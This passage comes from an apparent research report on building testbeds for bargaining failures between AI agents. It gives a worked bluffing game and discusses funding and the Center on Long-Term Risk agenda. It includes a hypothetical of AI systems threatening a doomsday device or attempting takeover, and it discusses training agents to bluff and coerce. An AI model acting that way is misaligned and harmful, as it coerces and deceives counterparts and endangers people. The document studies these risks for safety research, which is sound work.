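Commercial demand could have produced many of these tests regardless of what had held researchers back before. Companies now want agents that can negotiate. In December 2025, about seventy people at Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell for them for a week, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. Walmart uses automated negotiation with suppliers. Albayaydh and Zhao report that more than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a standard Google announced in 2025 to let agents from different companies delegate tasks and negotiate. Companies with such agents have a reason to pay for tests of them, and no comparable market existed for agents that negotiate in a gridworld. This demand would also favour the measures that researchers chose, since a company that buys a negotiating agent wants to know how good a price the agent gets.

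Benchmarks for language models have also multiplied in general, and some of the new bargaining tests may be part of that growth. The share of tests that involve bargaining is therefore better evidence than their number. M3-Bench is some evidence that this share has risen, but it was designed to cover many kinds of social behaviour and is not a sample of the field. A fair comparison would count new commons tests and new bargaining tests over the same years, and no such count appears to exist.

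Finally, language models' training text includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ultimatum game and much advice on haggling. Xie and colleagues deliberately used well-studied games, so a model may recognise the game and give the textbook answer. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text, so they may share conventions such as splitting the difference. The gridworld agents that Stastny and colleagues trained had no such common background, and agents from separate training runs often clashed.

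High agreement rates could explain some of the missing data on breakdowns. Models reached a deal in nearly all of the supply-chain study's main negotiations and in at least 93 per cent of Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining trials. If different models reach deals about equally often, researchers would learn little from breakdown rates about which model is better, and they would have a good reason to leave the rates out whether or not they knew how to score a breakdown.

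## What it would take to build and use bargaining-failure testbeds

Builders could address each of the four explanations. They could report several measures, so that researchers do not have to agree on one. They could publish a fixed group of partners, so that rankings do not change with every new entrant. They could package a bargaining game with code and baselines, as DeepMind did with its commons games. And they could start with a game small enough to solve by hand, which would give them a reference solution without much mathematics.

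### A small worked design

Suppose two players have ten turns to divide 100 points. They alternate offers, and either may accept the other's last offer or walk away. Without a deal, each gets a private outside option worth 20 or 70 points with equal odds. Once per game, a player may also lock in a minimum share of 70, after which the program rejects any deal that gives that player less. The other player sees the lock two turns later.

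When a player locks at 70, it is hard to tell why. A player with an outside option of 70 needs that much anyway, so it loses nothing by locking. A player with an outside option of 20 is bluffing about its position, but the lock binds it just as firmly.

In a quarter of games, both players have outside options worth 70 points, and no deal is worth making. In another quarter, both have outside options worth 20, and a deal gains them 60 points in total. In the remaining half, one player has 70 and the other has 20, and a deal gains them only 10 in total. The average gain from a deal is 20 points per game.

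Some of that gain is out of reach while the options are secret. To find out how much, imagine a referee who asks both players for their options and then imposes a result. If both claim 20, they get 50 each, and if both claim 70, there is no deal. If only one claims 70, that player gets 70 and the other gets 30, but the referee approves the deal only with probability q. A player whose option is really 20 then averages

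- ½ × 50 + ½ × (30q + 20(1 − q)) = 35 + 5q by telling the truth, and
- ½ × (70q + 20(1 − q)) + ½ × 20 = 20 + 25q by claiming 70.

Players have an incentive to be honest only if q is at most ¾. The referee therefore has to reject a quarter of the deals between unequal players, which loses an average of 1.25 points a game. No rules of negotiation can do better without an outside subsidy, because a referee of this kind could reproduce the result of any equilibrium.

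The lock itself adds losses. In a one-move version, both players decide simultaneously whether to lock. If neither locks, they split the points evenly. If one locks, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both lock, they get their outside options. A player with an outside option of 70 always locks. For a player with an option of 20, locking gains 20 points if the other player doesn't lock (70 instead of 50) and loses 10 if the other does (20 instead of 30), so it is indifferent when the other locks two-thirds of the time. Half of all players have an option of 70, so in the symmetric equilibrium a player with 20 bluffs by locking one-third of the time.

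| Pairing | Worthwhile deals reached | Surplus lost beyond 1.25 | Average for each agent when its option is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both never bluff | 100% | −1.25 | 40 and 40 |
| Both bluff one time in three | 74% | 2.08 | 36.7 and 36.7 |
| One always bluffs, one never does | 67% | 1.25 | 45 and 30 |
| Both always bluff | 0% | 18.75 | 20 and 20 |

The first pair does better than any equilibrium allows, but only because neither agent takes advantage of the other. An opponent with an outside option of 20 could average 45 by bluffing against an agent that never bluffs. That is 8.3 more than it would get in the equilibrium, and the difference is a reasonable measure of the honest agent's exploitability. The third pair loses less surplus than the second, but one agent takes most of the benefit. A results page should therefore report the agreement rate, the surplus lost beyond the unavoidable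 amount, exploitability, and each agent's results broken down by its outside option and whether it made the opening offer. Adding these into a total score would hide the differences the game is designed to measure.

In the full ten-turn game, measuring exploitability takes more work, because someone has to train an opponent against a frozen copy of the agent. The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might gain more.

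The partners need as much care as the rules. A group of eight might include:

- one that insists on equal shares of the 100 points;
- one that divides the gain equally, which means 25 and 75 when the options are 20 and 70;
- one that locks at once, one that never locks and one that concedes slowly;
- three agents from separate training runs.

The equal-shares partner turns down 25 even when it would get only 20 without a deal, so it misses deals that the second partner would accept. Reports should give results for each partner separately, because an average depends on the mix of partners, as the concert tournament showed.

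Experimenters could also switch each feature off. For example, if both players can see that each has an option of 20, neither has to fear that the other's option is really 70. In the symmetric equilibrium, each then locks two-thirds of the time, and their locks clash in 44 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent when the options are secret. Testing several delays also matters, as the earlier lock game showed.

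### What a shared release needs

The one-move version has a known solution, and a designer could try Konicki and colleagues' algorithm on short versions of the full game. A release would also need working baselines, including at least one learning agent that does better than walking away. Starting without one is discouraging, as Benac and colleagues' benchmark shows.

Once a testbed is built, somebody has to fix bugs, hide some partner agents from developers and rerun old agents when the rules change. Academic grants rarely pay for this. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, did plan for it. ARIA is building the Arena, a public competition in which AI agents deal with each other under attack. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, the agency sought a partner to design, build and maintain the Arena, and planned to launch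 it in the third quarter of 2026. Adding a bargaining game to an existing competition of this kind would cost much less than starting a new competition.

A dedicated contest would attract entrants, but prizes for rank can distort bargaining. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (July 2026), Caspar Oesterheld points out that an entrant can rise in the rankings by harming a rival. In the pie game, a player with an outside option of 20 who faces a lock gains 10 by accepting 30, but the deal may give a close rival 50 points more than no deal would. A player who cares only about rank might refuse the deal, and the organisers would record a bargaining failure caused by their own prize.

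Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants into two groups at random. Each agent plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own, so nobody gains rank by hurting an opponent. But each agent then meets about half as many opponents, so its score measures its ability less precisely. Outsiders could also merge the two rankings and restore the incentive to hurt opponents, so Oesterheld suggests that organisers might publish less detail. That would be hard to accept for a research benchmark that exists to publish detailed results. Even with split groups, prizes for the top few places favour risky strategies, such as locking every time and hoping to meet partners who give way.

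### The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda

The most specific plan for testing incompatible demands is DiGiovanni's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk released in April 2026. It concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that benefit every side. The worry is that AI systems, or the people directing them, will make crude commitments early that rule out such improvements later.

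In the agenda's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One insists on half. The other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. A safe improvement would keep both demands but change what follows a refusal, so that each side attempts a takeover without the device. Both sides prefer this outcome, though it is still bad, and neither has to accept the other's idea of fairness.

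The planned evaluations test current models for failures of behaviour and reasoning. Behavioural failures include recommending an irreversible commitment, including when a user asks for one, and failing to suggest a safe improvement where it is clearly advisable. Reasoning failures include misjudging whether a proposal is a safe improvement even when given the definition, treating a disputed question as settled, and committing in a high-stakes case without using the available time and tools to learn more.

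DiGiovanni plans to start with conversations, move on to negotiations between models that delegate to subagents, and then use richer environments. The agenda lists Welfare Diplomacy, MACHIAVELLI (a set of text adventure games that tests whether agents behave unethically) and Project Kahn (a simulated nuclear crisis). None of these was built around the lock-in problem, so the team would have to add it.

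The evaluations target narrow, unambiguous mistakes because AI companies may change their models in response to the results. DiGiovanni warns that an intervention meant to keep safe improvements available could have large, harmful side effects. For example, training a model to make lower demands might make it easier to exploit. Correcting a clear mistake about a proposal's effects is less risky, but evaluations limited to such mistakes leave most bargaining behaviour untested.

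Even a real improvement can backfire, as in this version of the pie game. Suppose both players know that each has an outside option of 20, and that if both lock, they fight and get nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each locks 40 per cent of the time and averages 42. The players then agree that if both lock, they will skip the fight and take their outside options.

| | Each locks | Average for each |
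|---|---|---|
| A clash leads to a fight | 40% | 42.0 |
| No fight, same behaviour as before | 40% | 45.2 |
| No fight, new equilibrium | 67% | 36.7 |

Both players gain if they carry on as before. But a clash is now less frightening, so each has a reason to lock more often, and both end up worse off than before the agreement.

DiGiovanni's answer is a condition called participation independence, under which an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement. A testbed could check this by running the same agents with and without a participating counterpart and comparing their demands. The agenda leaves open whether this condition is enough and also considers a stricter one.

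### Who is asking and paying

The Cooperative AI Foundation is the main charity in this area, and its stated priorities favour tests of conflicting interests. Its *Research Grants 2025* states that the most important failures of cooperation occur when agents have different objectives, so projects in which all agents share a goal are less likely to get funding. Its earlier grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* describes a high-priority area that seeks definitions and measures, and it separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. This distinction matters for bargaining because an agent may know how to reach a compromise and still hold out.

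The grants fund both bargaining and commons work. Cooperative AI Foundation records list $347,424 for Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at Michigan, two of the researchers behind the equilibrium algorithm, to measure cooperation among competing AI systems by its outcomes. Another $450,000 went to a project at Washington and Berkeley that includes a benchmark of negotiation and deception in conversation. Work on cooperative norms, including the fishing game GovSim, received $293,574. In a later list, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) reports $150,974 for Eugene Vinitsky at New York University to train agents that adapt quickly to unknown partners. That project uses Welfare Diplomacy and tests how well its agents resist exploitation.

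The largest funding offer, supported by Google.org, is up to $10 million for research on large numbers of AI agents that different parties build and deploy. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced it on 11 June 2026 in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Awards are capped at $300,000 in the lower tier and $1 million in the upper tier.

In its call *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences describes testbeds as the "first major bottleneck". It also seeks ways for agents to make credible commitments without third-party enforcement, for instance by delegating to subagents whose code others can check. It asks especially for commitments that depend on each other and for verifiable ways to revoke them.

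Revocable locks would be a natural addition to the pie game, but DiGiovanni gives a reason to doubt that they solve the problem. An opponent who knows that a system will drop its demand when it discovers a clash can exploit this by demanding more, so the system may prefer a lock it cannot undo.

The word "bargaining" does not appear in the call, whose closest topics are commitment, defences against threats, and what agents should do when an agreement breaks down. The pie game alone would probably not qualify, because the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes "toy systems", including simple games that lack a credible method for extending the results to language-model agents with tools and memory. The call also rules out work on making individual agents more cooperative if it is evaluated only on pairs of agents. An applicant would have to present the game as the first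 stage of a larger project.

Applications to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* closed in early August, with decisions promised for autumn 2026. The foundation's blog, last updated on 9 September, lists no awards, so it is too early to know whether any of the money will go to bargaining. The latest post, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, names deceptive bargaining among the dangers of agents that pursue their own interests, but its experiments use CoopEval, a benchmark whose four main games are all social dilemmas.

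ARIA's separate Scaling Trust programme has nearly £50 million in funding. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Dovetail, in which Samuele Marro of the Institute for Decentralized AI works on automatically designing rules for interaction between agents. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro describes an earlier exploratory project in which his team studied whether language-model agents that do not trust each other can negotiate contracts and keep to them. This comes close to the missing kind of test, although the aim is to make agreements work rather than to find out why agents fail to reach them.

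### Could the tests train better threateners?

Agents can also learn to make threats in a testbed with a lock-in move. In the pie game, an agent that bluffs against partners who never bluff raises its average reward from 40 to 45 when its option is 20. A developer who trained on that reward would get an agent that bluffs. Measuring exploitability has the same problem, because it requires building the opponent that best exploits the agent.

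The foundation accepts in its guidance that many of the relevant skills are dual-use, and it favors measures that separate desirable uses from undesirable ones. It also gave Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop ways of measuring AI systems' coercive capabilities and to model the risks at different levels. The grant summary notes that some skills behind coercion are also essential for cooperation, such as the ability to make credible commitments. An agent needs that ability to make either threats or promises convincing.

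One reply is that developers will train negotiators anyway, since companies already want agents that get good prices, and with a public test buyers and regulators can at least see which agents do it by bluffing. That is fairly persuasive for a game as small as this one, from which a capable laboratory would learn very little, but less so for a realistic environment that includes a trained exploiter. Builders could publish the rules and results but keep the exploiter and the strongest partners on their own server. DiGiovanni takes a similar precaution with a planned benchmark of how well models do research on safe improvements. The default is to use it internally and not give it to AI companies as a training target.

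Other researchers can't fully check a result if they can't see the partner agents used to produce it, which is a drawback of restricting access. Reporting each agent's effect on its partner would also help, and it requires no secrecy. When a constant bluffer is paired with an honest agent, for example, the report would show both the bluffer's 45 and its partner's 30. People could still train agents to get the 45, but it would be harder to advertise the result as good negotiation.

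### Would the results carry over?

Researchers might learn little about the systems they worry about from even a safe and well-maintained testbed. The foundation warns applicants that theoretical work based on very restrictive assumptions is unlikely to yield much insight into advanced AI. The pie game has two possible outside options, one kind of lock, and perfect enforcement by a program. Real parties may not know what is on the table, may not believe each other's locks, and may invent moves the designer did not anticipate. DiGiovanni is also unsure how well evidence from current models will transfer to future ones, and expects obvious failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

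The Cooperative AI Foundation's call *Sandboxes and Testbeds* asks for environments with realistic numbers of frontier agents that use tools and memory over long periods, and for a principled account of when the results should be trusted. But realistic environments lose the main advantage of a small game, which is that researchers can calculate how many deals ought to fail. Nobody can calculate this for a simulated marketplace with a hundred agents, so a researcher who sees 30 per cent of deals fail there cannot tell whether the agents bargained badly.

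The two kinds of test are therefore more useful together. Researchers could give the same agents the pie game as a bare table of payoffs, then as a conversation, and then as a purchasing task with emails, contracts and other suppliers, changing one feature at a time. They would not expect the share of worthwhile deals reached to stay at 74 per cent, but they could reasonably hope that the agents would rank in the same order and that pairs which clash in the pie game would also clash in the later versions. The ranking in Benac and colleagues' benchmark mostly held in larger games, which is mildly encouraging, though the small and large games were both abstract and had the same rules. If the ranking changed at each stage, the pie game would still be good for finding bugs in the measures, but researchers should not use it to predict how deployed agents will bargain.
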